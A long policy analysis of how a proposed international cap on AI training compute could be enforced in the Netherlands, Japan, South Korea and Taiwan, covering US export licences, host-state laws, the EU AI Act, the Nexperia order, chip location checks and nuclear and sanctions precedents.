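Chips sold before the rule would be harder to cover. The Korean government received its 10,104 GPUs without any such condition, and BIS cannot add one to a completed sale. Together, those GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours. BIS could demand that the government accept limits on its old chips in return for new ones, and that might well work, but South Korea would then have agreed to those limits.

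An owner might also exceed the cap without doing anything that needs a licence. AIST got its H200s for AI research, including training. If it trained a larger model next year, the user and purpose would be the same, so BIS would struggle to call the run an in-country transfer. The same is true of idle chips. By Telecompaper's figures, the Korean government had unused GPUs equivalent to nearly 10,000 H100s in September. If someone could link them, a training run could exceed the draft's limit in a little over a day, and BIS would have no new purchase to refuse.

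Several owners could also pool their chips. If five Japanese companies each had 2,000 H100s and the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, each would need about 19 months to reach it alone, so none would look like much of a threat. Together they would need 117 days, plus whatever time they lost to slower connections between sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in this kind of distributed training to make it necessary to monitor even fairly small data centres.

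A carefully written licence condition could forbid pooling, but only for companies whose chips came with that condition. If two of the five had bought their chips earlier, BIS would have no promise from them to enforce. A Japanese law could apply to the training run and everyone in Japan who took part, regardless of when they got their chips.

Almost all AI chips have some American connection, which supports the case for US leverage. Nvidia designs most of them, and the advanced computing rule covers most of its rivals' products, probably including the chips that Samsung makes for Rebellions. The main exceptions are chips too slow to meet the rule's technical thresholds and Chinese chips whose makers disregard American law.

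The reply is right about jurisdiction, but it does not address the owner who changes nothing. Although AIST's machine contains many American-designed chips, BIS would still struggle to apply its controls to a larger training run on it.

### How BIS would know

A licence condition is also hard to enforce if nobody can measure the training run. Aguirre argues that chips can include a meter that permits a certain amount of training and then stops it until someone renews the permission, and that current chips already have the hardware for a first version. A cap would then need only a handful of large companies to cooperate. If he is right, Washington could do a great deal to enforce a cap through Nvidia.

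*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable government's covert attempts to break them. They hope engineers could then fit the controls to existing chips in one or two years, if someone had kept track of where the chips were. Aguirre's plan may become workable, but a cap adopted in 2027 would have to rely mostly on logs and inspections.

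Those inspections are much harder if the cap is low. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a forbidden run is harder to detect when it is a small fraction of all the computing under supervision, since it may fall within the margin of error. South Korea's planned 260,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 minutes, using about 1/18,000 of their annual capacity. No one is likely to account for a national fleet that precisely. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy the whole fleet for 20 days, and inspectors with access to the data centres could hardly miss it.

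A low cap makes Washington more dependent on the host state to let US officials check the logs on site, because remote evidence and company reports leave more room for a violation.

### Capping a country's total capacity

American licences are better suited to capping total capacity. Because owners replace AI chips every few years, a limit on new supply gradually becomes a limit on the total. If South Korea could import 50,000 H100-equivalents a year and chips lasted five years, imported capacity would level off at about 250,000, well under half of what the Nvidia plan would provide.

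Reaching that point would take years, and the quota would miss chips that Korean companies made and installed at home, while encouraging them to make more. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that the 2025 ceilings could have pushed countries towards rival AI technology led by China. South Korea and Japan would be less likely to buy Chinese chips than Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, but they are better able to build their own. A strict American quota would increase demand for chips from Korean companies such as Rebellions.

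A capacity cap also affects the use of finished models. Hospitals, banks and phone companies run these models on the same chips used for training, so a low cap could make ordinary AI services scarce and expensive. Governments would probably want to decide for themselves who got the available computing power, and a licensing officer in Washington would be poorly placed to choose between a hospital in Busan and a bank in Seoul.

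The allies would also notice that an export quota does not limit computing inside the United States. It would limit the share held by countries that now have very little computing power, while the United States, which has three-quarters of the total, could keep expanding. Congress could pass a separate cap on American computing, but the other governments would want assurance that it would stay in force. They could reasonably ask for that assurance in a treaty before accepting their own ceilings.

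### A government's own training runs

Under Article IV, each party enforces the limits on everyone in its jurisdiction and also agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" itself. This matters because governments are major users of AI chips. If the treaty covered SoftBank but not the Japanese government's ABCI 3.0 supercomputer, the state could still train models it had forbidden companies to train, and a defence ministry might do so in secret.

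BIS can refuse to license chip sales to another government's ministry, and a ministry that buys chips under licence accepts the conditions. But the United States has few ways to punish a ministry that breaks them. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts generally cannot hear cases about another government's non-commercial acts. Prosecuting researchers at Japan's AIST for following their government's instructions would be an extraordinary step to take against an ally. The remaining penalty is to stop supplying the government, including armed forces that the United States has good reasons to keep well equipped.

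The United States could also waive the condition for a Japanese military project, and China might never learn of the waiver. If Japan had ratified the treaty, the project would violate it even with US permission.

Experience with nuclear technology suggests that restricting supplies has a limited effect on a state's policy. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, BIS put many Indian state laboratories and companies on the Entity List. India found it harder to buy some equipment but kept its weapons, and the United States later took most of the laboratories and companies off the list. India already had the bomb and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

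South Korea was more dependent. In the mid-1970s it was exploring a nuclear weapon and planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. The United States and Canada, which were helping to finance and build its reactors, threatened to withhold their support. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and dropped the purchase in January 1976. The pressure worked, and one result was a Korean promise to the treaty's other members, backed by international inspections to check it.

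## What the host states' own laws cover today

If an AI agreement took effect before any parliament had passed a law to implement it, the allied chip states would have to carry it out with their existing powers. They could block exports of many machines and chips. Their powers over equipment that stays in the country are weaker, and lawmakers wrote most of those powers for other purposes.

### Licences for goods that leave

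The Netherlands has the export power that matters most to an AI agreement, because it covers the machines that every leading-edge fab needs. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires licences for listed goods with both civilian and military uses. Article 9 lets a member state control other goods for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government did so in June 2023. Its ministerial order, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), prohibits exporting the listed chipmaking machines without a licence from the trade minister. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can withdraw it if the exporter breaks them or if foreign or security policy requires it.

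The Dutch controls apply well beyond China, unlike BIS's rule for foreign-made chipmaking machines, so ASML needs Dutch permission to send an EUV machine to Tainan or Icheon. The Dutch government could therefore slow the growth of Taiwanese and Korean fabs without a new statute. It can also act quickly, as it did in September 2024, when the minister published a longer control list that took effect the next day.

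The Dutch list also covers some upgrades, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues may not. The current version, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), includes equipment designed to raise the output of certain immersion machines by as little as 1 per cent.

The Dutch government would need a legal ground to refuse ASML an export license, and ASML could challenge the refusal in a Dutch court. Article 15 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation requires licensing officials to consider the state's international commitments, including those in treaties it has ratified, so ratifying an AI agreement would make refusals easier to defend.

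Japan controls exports through its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which it used in July 2023 to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Act also requires permission to give controlled technology to a non-resident, even inside Japan. Tokyo Electron might need that permission before showing some of its designs to a Chinese inspector.

South Korea requires licences to export strategic goods under its Foreign Trade Act and has a separate law to protect industrial technology, which it has used to stop companies from transferring know-how to China when this would hurt Korean competitiveness, even without a military connection. Taiwan requires licences to export "strategic high-tech commodities" and restricts how its companies and engineers may help Chinese chipmakers. Under its National Security Act, an engineer who passed core chip secrets to China without authorisation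 could face 12 years in prison. Any Taiwanese law that admitted Chinese inspectors would have to address that offence.

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, an early 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares allies' export control systems with the American one. It found that allies can generally put advanced chips and machines on their own control lists, but that none has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule or a full equivalent of the Entity List. EU states have to use sanctions to block a particular buyer, and Japan's list covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. After the study was published, Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its own list in June 2025.

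CSIS attributes the allies' weaker controls only partly to missing legal powers, since the Dutch and Japanese governments both used existing law to impose controls in 2023. Both announced their plans in March, but the Japanese controls did not begin until July and the Dutch ones until September. In June and July, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Announcing a treaty limit on machines months before enforcing it would give chipmakers everywhere the same reason to stock up.

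None of these licence requirements applies to an ordinary sale of goods within the host state. When TSMC sells AI chips to a server maker in Taoyuan, nothing leaves Taiwan, so its trade officials cannot block the sale by refusing an export licence. The same is true in Japan when Tokyo Electron delivers a coating machine to Rapidus in Hokkaido. American export law goes further than the host state's on local sales, because the EAR cover in-country transfers.

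Companies can also move production across the border. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea.

### From Veldhoven to Dresden

TSMC and three European partners are building a fab in Dresden, and ASML can send machines there without an export licence. The explanatory note to the Dutch order defines export as taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so a delivery to Germany does not count. Transfers between member states need a licence only for the especially sensitive goods listed in Annex IV of the Dual-Use Regulation. Many of these goods are nuclear, according to the Austrian Ministry of Economy, Energy and Tourism's *Intra-Union Transfer of Dual-Use Items*, and the annex does not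 include lithography machines.

As an exception, a member state may require a licence if it knows that the goods will leave the EU from another member state without further processing. The Dutch authorities could use this to stop a machine bound for Shanghai via Dresden, but not one that would stay in Dresden.

If the German fab later sold the machine to a buyer in Asia, German officials would handle the export licence. This became simpler in November 2025, when the EU added much of the Dutch list to its common control list. One class of slightly less precise immersion machines remained only on the Dutch list, so controlling their export from Germany would depend on German measures.

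To carry out an AI agreement, the Netherlands could therefore limit machine deliveries to Taiwan by refusing export licences, but it could not do the same for fabs in Germany or Ireland, where Intel already uses EUV machines, because those deliveries need no such licence. Closing that gap would probably require an EU-level measure.

### What AI developers have to report

The EU AI Act, which applies directly in the Netherlands, is the closest thing in the four states to a reporting system for large training runs. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends.

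The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, in some cases until August 2028, but not the duties on the largest models.

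Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order its withdrawal from the market, but it cannot forbid a training run for being too large. The Act's prohibitions concern uses such as social scoring, and its duties apply largely to models placed on the EU market. Models used only for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, so a Dutch laboratory could train a very large model for the defence ministry without notifying the Commission. The Dutch government cannot lower the computing threshold that triggers notification, because that power belongs to the Commission.

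South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for the most powerful models a world first, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026), although the EU's had already applied for five months. The Korean threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute, ten times the EU's, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Under the Act, a model must also use cutting-edge technology and be capable of significantly affecting safety and fundamental rights to be covered (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*).

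Developers of such models must manage risks throughout each model's life, prepare for incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate, but it can fine a company at most 30 million won (about $20,300), and only after the company ignores an order to correct the problem, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. The maximum fine is less than the price of one H100. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

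The law probably covers no Korean model yet. SK Telecom's A.X K1 used only about a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. When the government presented the draft decree in September 2025, it said that no model anywhere had reached the threshold, according to Asia Business Daily. This was doubtful, since Epoch AI had estimated that Grok 4, by the American company xAI, used about five times that amount.

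Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, sets up a national AI strategy under the prime minister and lets the government study harmful incidents and advise companies, which are expected to cooperate. It sets no computing threshold, requires no reports on training and imposes no fines. Under this law, SoftBank could start a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP without reporting it.

Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, mainly places duties on the government. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must develop a way to classify AI risks, and other agencies have two years to revise their own laws. Those revisions may create duties for companies, but the Act sets no limit on AI training and no fines.

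The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require reports on runs of 10²² FLOP or more, a thousandth of the EU threshold and a ten-thousandth of the Korean one. Seoul could narrow the gap fairly easily because its threshold is set by a decree, which the government can change without the National Assembly. The government would then receive many more safety reports, but the ministry still could not refuse permission for a run.

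### Land and electricity

Host states already limit computing on their own territory through planning and electricity rules. Since 2024, the Netherlands has barred new data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and need at least 70 megawatts, except at Eemshaven and Middenmeer. In 2024, Taiwan's state power company stopped approving data centres above 5 megawatts in the north because electricity was short there. South Korea requires grid impact assessments for large new power users, including data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

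These rules affect where a company can build and how much power it can draw. Once a data centre has its grid connection, the company can replace old processors with faster ones and train any model it chooses.

EU energy law also creates a partial register by requiring data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 500 H100s, to report their energy and water use each year. Dutch officials could use those reports to find many sites they would want to inspect. However, the reports do not list chips, and the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is about thirty times lower than the reporting threshold.

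### The Dutch order at Nexperia

Governments have stronger powers in an emergency. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He used the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since it came into force in 1952. For up to a year, Nexperia needed permission to change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

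Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Karremans, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, accused its chief executive of moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that the executive owned, in a letter to parliament of 14 October (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). The order under the Goods Availability Act let Karremans block harmful decisions while ordinary production continued. He wrote that he had acted without instructions from any other country. But the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) mentions efforts to get Nexperia an exemption from a new American rule that extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, so American export policy was at least part of the context.

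The day after the order, some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that deals with company disputes. The court suspended the chief executive and put almost all the shares under independent management. On 4 October, China began requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which cut and package wafers made in Europe. Some customers ran short of chips and had to stop production.

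The United States and China announced on 1 November that they had agreed on a way to restart the exports. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after seven weeks. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a second letter dated the same day, says the suspension would help the talks with China. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or know-how between its sites.

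In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber, a Dutch court, ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia's management, as Hamel reported in *Dutch court orders investigation into China-owned Nexperia* (2026). A Chinese court later froze more than €270 million of the company's assets, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026). In November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and Nexperia's Chinese unit to stop interfering with the business, according to the company's account in Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) that Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

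Nexperia's Chinese unit has been replacing its European supplies. Headquarters stopped sending it wafers in late 2025, and by August 2026 the unit's chief executive was describing its chipmaking as almost entirely local in *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (2026), an article on a Chinese government website. He had strong reason to exaggerate, but the unit has clearly kept operating. The Dutch authorities could protect the plants and patents in Europe but had much less control over what happened in China.

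### Could the same law enforce a treaty?

On paper, the Goods Availability Act gives ministers broad powers over a factory or data centre. The original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), lets a minister forbid owners to process goods, move them or change how they use them without written permission. "Goods" includes almost any property. An order can cover a single owner or a whole class of owners, and deliberately breaking it can lead to two years in prison.

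Officials can enter workplaces with police help, examine records and bring other people with them. Karremans appointed supervisors under the same article on the day of the Nexperia order (Staatscourant, *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*, 2025). A creative government lawyer could argue that these powers are enough to limit ASML's output, stop a data centre's chips from being moved and let foreign inspectors accompany officials.

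The purpose is a problem, though, because the Act exists to keep goods available in war and related emergencies, while a production cap is meant to make some goods scarcer. A minister might argue that dangerous AI is an emergency, and a court might accept that for a few months, but the argument would be harder to defend for decades. The government describes the Act as an exceptional measure aimed at individual companies, for cases where no other means would be enough.

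The state must also compensate owners for their losses. If the Netherlands held ASML well below its planned output, compensation could reach billions of euros a year. Inspectors who came as companions would have to keep any secrets they learned, and this duty would conflict with the draft treaty's rules on sharing information.

Other parties would also worry that a minister could easily lift an order. Karremans suspended his to improve relations with China, and a future minister could do the same with an order enforcing a treaty limit that hurt Dutch exports. The Act would be more useful as a stopgap if the Netherlands had ratified an agreement but was still writing its implementing law. A temporary order could then keep machines and chips where they were until parliament passed that law.

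### Existing powers compared

The table covers the laws described here but not the arrangements for nuclear and chemical inspections, which do not extend to chip factories or data centres.

| Host state | Cap production | Compel a register | Limit training | Admit inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Can refuse licences for machines leaving the EU. An emergency order might restrict output for a time. | Large data centres report energy use, but not chips. | No cap. Developers notify the Commission above 10²⁵ FLOP if the AI Act applies. | Dutch officials could enter under an emergency order and bring others. Foreign inspectors have no right of their own. |
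| Japan | Can refuse export licences for listed equipment, but cannot cap output for the home market. | No duty to report chips or clusters. | No cap and no compulsory report. | No right of entry for AI inspectors. Showing them controlled technology may need permission. |
| South Korea | Can restrict exports of strategic goods and key technology, but cannot cap output for the home market. | Can investigate AI companies, but has no general register of chips. | No cap. Safety duties and reports begin at 10²⁶ FLOP. | Korean officials can investigate under the AI law. Foreign inspectors have no right of entry. |
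| Taiwan | Can restrict exports of strategic goods, but cannot cap output for the home market. | No duty to report chips or clusters. | No cap and no compulsory report. | No right of entry for AI inspectors. Secrecy law could obstruct Chinese ones. |

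## Conditions suppliers can attach, and what host states do when they object

The case for relying on American leverage is that a company in Seoul or Groningen that needs the next generation of Nvidia chips has to get them from an American supplier, and the US government can set conditions on the sale. The company might have to register its chips, admit auditors, report large training runs and keep those runs below a limit. These are most of the duties in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and they would bind the company as terms of sale, without a vote in its country's parliament.

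A company that bought without conditions in 2025 will probably need to buy again by 2030, and Washington can also threaten many large buyers' US business. BIS could impose the terms within weeks, while four separate ratifications could take years.

At least one foreign company has accepted intrusive terms. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sold its Chinese investments and began removing Huawei equipment from its data centres to reassure Washington. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, under binding assurances that the American and Emirati governments helped to shape. No American statute required G42 to remove the equipment, but it wanted American chips and investment.

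### Terms for data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), introduced in October 2024, lets the bureau approve a foreign data centre in advance, so that suppliers can ship AI chips there without a licence for each order. In return, the operator discloses its customers and security arrangements, reports on its chips and accepts visits from American officials.

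The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now repealed, would have divided this approval into two types. A national approval would have covered data centres in one country. A universal approval would have let a company from the United States or a close ally build in most of the world, if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. For example, a Korean cloud company with 100,000 H100s could have put at most 7,000 of them in Malaysia.

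The percentages gave BIS a lot of control over where a Korean company put its chips, but a company that built only in South Korea could have used the exemption for allies instead. To limit training inside the allied chip states, BIS would have to write new conditions and bring back a licence requirement for those states.

Newer terms have come through deals between governments. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop US technology from being diverted. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. The allied chip states have made looser commitments. In December 2025 Japan and South Korea signed the Pax Silica declaration on technology supply chains, which is not legally binding. The Emirates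 and Qatar joined the following month.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has even attached conditions to computing inside China. Its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, makes customer screening to prevent unauthorised remote access a condition of a licence. The November 2026 rule on remote access also puts pressure on governments. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system.

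Allies can also apply some pressure, however. Morrison Foerster notes that the Trump administration decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from partner governments and industry.

### Withholding parts and support

Washington could threaten to cut off repairs, spare parts and software updates for chips that a company already owns. This would seriously hurt a fab, whose output would probably begin to fall within months if every foreign supplier left, but it would harm a data centre much less.

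Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 gives a rough idea of how quickly a cluster would lose chips. The run used 16,384 H100s, and faults in the chips or their memory interrupted it 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, which is far too pessimistic, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 H100s who could get no replacements would still have about 7,500 after three years. Those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 hours.

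The software would also keep working, because an H100 runs with the drivers and programming tools already installed on its server. Its owner would stop getting security fixes and support for new kinds of model. That would be a nuisance for a commercial cloud company, but a government laboratory with one important training run to finish could tolerate it.

Threatening to withdraw support is therefore more useful than withdrawing it. An operator that expects years of help from Nvidia has a reason to keep its promises, and it has less reason to do so once Nvidia withdraws that help.

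### Chips that report where they are

Congress may soon require AI chips to have features that help officials locate them. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on AI chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one. It would therefore cover a sale between two companies in Kaohsiung, Taiwan.

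According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the department could choose among inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls the inspections "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could bring missing chips back for the day.

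Signals would be harder to fake. A trusted server sends the chip a request over the internet and times its reply, which the chip makes using a secret key that identifies it. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server in Kaohsiung gets an answer within 3 milliseconds of its request, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The Chinese city of Xiamen is just beyond that distance. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make a chip in Shanghai answer quickly enough to seem to be in Kaohsiung unless someone has extracted the key.

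The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America. Foster has nothing from the company in writing. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that can estimate where a customer's chips are, so at least basic location checks look feasible.

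Location checks would give Washington part of the register that an AI agreement needs, but they would mostly cover new chips and would not show what a chip is computing. A server in Kaohsiung checking an H200's location would get the same reply whether the chip was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Limits on use, such as the renewable permissions in Anthony Aguirre's plan, would be far more powerful because a supplier could stop a chip remotely. The Chip Security Act does not require such limits, and current chip meters are not reliable enough for governments to depend on. Buyers would also resist. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. Buyers in allied states, such as a Korean hospital or the Dutch defence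 ministry, might be just as reluctant to buy a processor that its US supplier could turn off.

### Penalties and the ZTE case

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, shows how much the United States can extract from a company without a treaty. After illegally shipping American goods to Iran and North Korea, ZTE lied about disciplining the staff responsible. In April 2018 BIS barred it from receiving American products. Within a month, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main business.

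To get the ban lifted, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and agreed to host for ten years compliance officials chosen by BIS. If the US government could place monitors inside a Chinese company, it could presumably do the same at a Korean cloud company that had broken a training limit.

ZTE was unusually exposed because it could not build its products without American chips. China's leaders also chose to negotiate on its behalf instead of forbidding it to cooperate. President Trump pressed for a settlement after Xi Jinping asked him to, so even in this case the penalty depended on relations between the two governments.

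### What nuclear agreements let Washington veto

In nuclear power, the United States has for decades controlled what other countries do at home with its exports. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country that has no cooperation agreement with the United States. Since 1978, the law has generally required new agreements to bar the partner from enriching or reprocessing the material without American consent. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or bombs. The consent right also covers fuel from other countries if it has been used in an American-supplied reactor.

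South Korea has been under this constraint for half a century, though it has more than 20 reactors and the skills to build a reprocessing plant. When its 1970s agreement with the United States was about to expire, it asked for advance consent to reprocess used fuel. The United States refused, and after a two-year extension the governments signed a new agreement in June 2015. The agreement allows some research on used fuel in existing laboratories and refers larger proposals to a joint commission. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to Korean enrichment and reprocessing, within the terms of the agreement.

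An agreement on AI chips could copy this structure. Buyers would need American consent for any training run above a certain size, and the condition could follow the resulting model as nuclear conditions follow plutonium. Those nuclear conditions are the best precedent for the view that a supplier can govern what its customers do at home.

But South Korea accepted these terms in an agreement that binds it under international law, not in a purchase order. The consent right also covers only particular material and equipment, not everything nuclear in South Korea. To rule out enrichment and reprocessing anywhere on a partner's territory, whatever the source of the material, the United States needed a broader promise. Taiwan gave one in an agreement that took effect in 2014. The two sides' unofficial representative offices signed it, a method that could also be useful for an AI agreement.

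Partners with alternatives have been harder to control. In 1977 the Carter administration tried to stop Japan from reprocessing American-supplied fuel at its new plant in Tokai. Japan objected strongly, and the two governments agreed to limit the plant to 99 tonnes over two years. The European Atomic Energy Community, whose existing agreement gave the United States no general veto over reprocessing, resisted even more firmly when Washington demanded one after the 1978 law. Europe had its own enrichment plants by then, including one at Almelo in the Netherlands. Successive presidents waived the new requirement every year until the old agreement expired in 1995, and the replacement gave the Europeans advance consent to reprocess.

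### The Sensor case

The Netherlands has refused American export rules before, in a dispute about a gas pipeline. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment with American technology. Today's foreign direct product rule covers companies similar to that second group.

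Sensor Nederland was a Dutch company with a parent in Houston. It had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French buyer that wanted them for the Soviet Union. Sensor then told the buyer that the American embargo prevented delivery. The buyer sued in The Hague, and the president of the district court ruled on 17 September 1982.

The judge held that Dutch law governed the contract. A Dutch court could still apply a foreign rule if the contract had a close enough connection with the other country and international law allowed that country to make the rule. Sensor's nationality could not justify applying the embargo to it, because a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States treated a company formed under Dutch law as Dutch, even with an American owner. The embargo served American foreign policy, which the judge did not accept as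 protection of the state's own security. Nor could he see how a non-American company's sale of goods from outside the United States would have direct and illicit effects there. He ordered Sensor to deliver, with a penalty for each day of delay.

France ordered Dresser France, another American subsidiary, to ship compressors for the pipeline, and Britain ordered several companies to honour their contracts. The companies shipped, and the United States barred them from receiving some or all American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, eight weeks after the Dutch ruling. His administration presented this as part of a wider understanding with its allies on trade with the Soviet bloc.

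The ruling would help a Dutch company today if a US training cap led Microsoft's Dutch subsidiary to cut it off. The company could argue that the subsidiary was Dutch and that their contract took priority over the cap. But the ruling was an urgent, preliminary decision by one judge, and it concerned goods that were not American. An Nvidia chip has a much stronger connection to the United States than Sensor's geophones did. The US government could also argue that a dangerous AI model trained in the Netherlands might harm people in the United States, which is a stronger basis for jurisdiction than its objections to events in Poland were in the Sensor case.

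### The EU's blocking statute

The European Union has a general law for such conflicts, the blocking statute (Regulation 2271/96), adopted in 1996, when Congress extended American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya to foreign companies. It forbids EU companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex unless the European Commission gives permission. It also bars European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover their losses.

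The statute's hardest test was Iran. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in May 2018 and began to restore its sanctions, and in August the EU added those sanctions to the statute's annex. Large European companies, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway. They had far more business in the United States, and European governments were reluctant to punish companies that were already losing money.

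Courts have given the statute some force. In 2019 a court in The Hague relied on it to order the software company Exact to keep supplying a distributor that served Cuba. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between Bank Melli Iran and a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests it did so to obey a listed American law, the company must prove otherwise. The court also said judges must consider whether enforcing the ban would impose a disproportionate cost on the company.

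The annex does not include the EAR, so ASML and Dutch data centres are allowed to obey American chip rules. The Commission could propose adding another law to the annex, and the change would take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states objected.

The pipeline dispute and the Iran sanctions had different results partly because the governments made different demands. In 1982 France ordered a named company to ship particular machines. In 2018 the EU forbade companies to obey the US sanctions but could not make them want to trade with Iran, and most could invent a commercial reason to leave. A host state that objected to a US limit on training would be in a better position than the EU was over Iran, because the data centre would be on its territory and it could give the operator direct orders.

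### The MATCH Act

The latest dispute over American leverage concerns chipmaking machines. A bill called the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give allied governments 150 days to match US controls on sales to China. If they did not, the United States would apply its own restrictions to their companies.

The bill would in effect end ASML's sales of new machines to China and stop the company from servicing machines already there, according to Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*. China provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

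The bill concerns sales and servicing in China. It would not limit how TSMC uses a machine in Tainan or what a Dutch laboratory trains in Groningen, so it is not a model for governing computing in allied states, but it is evidence of how allies react when Washington tries to impose a deadline instead of getting their consent.

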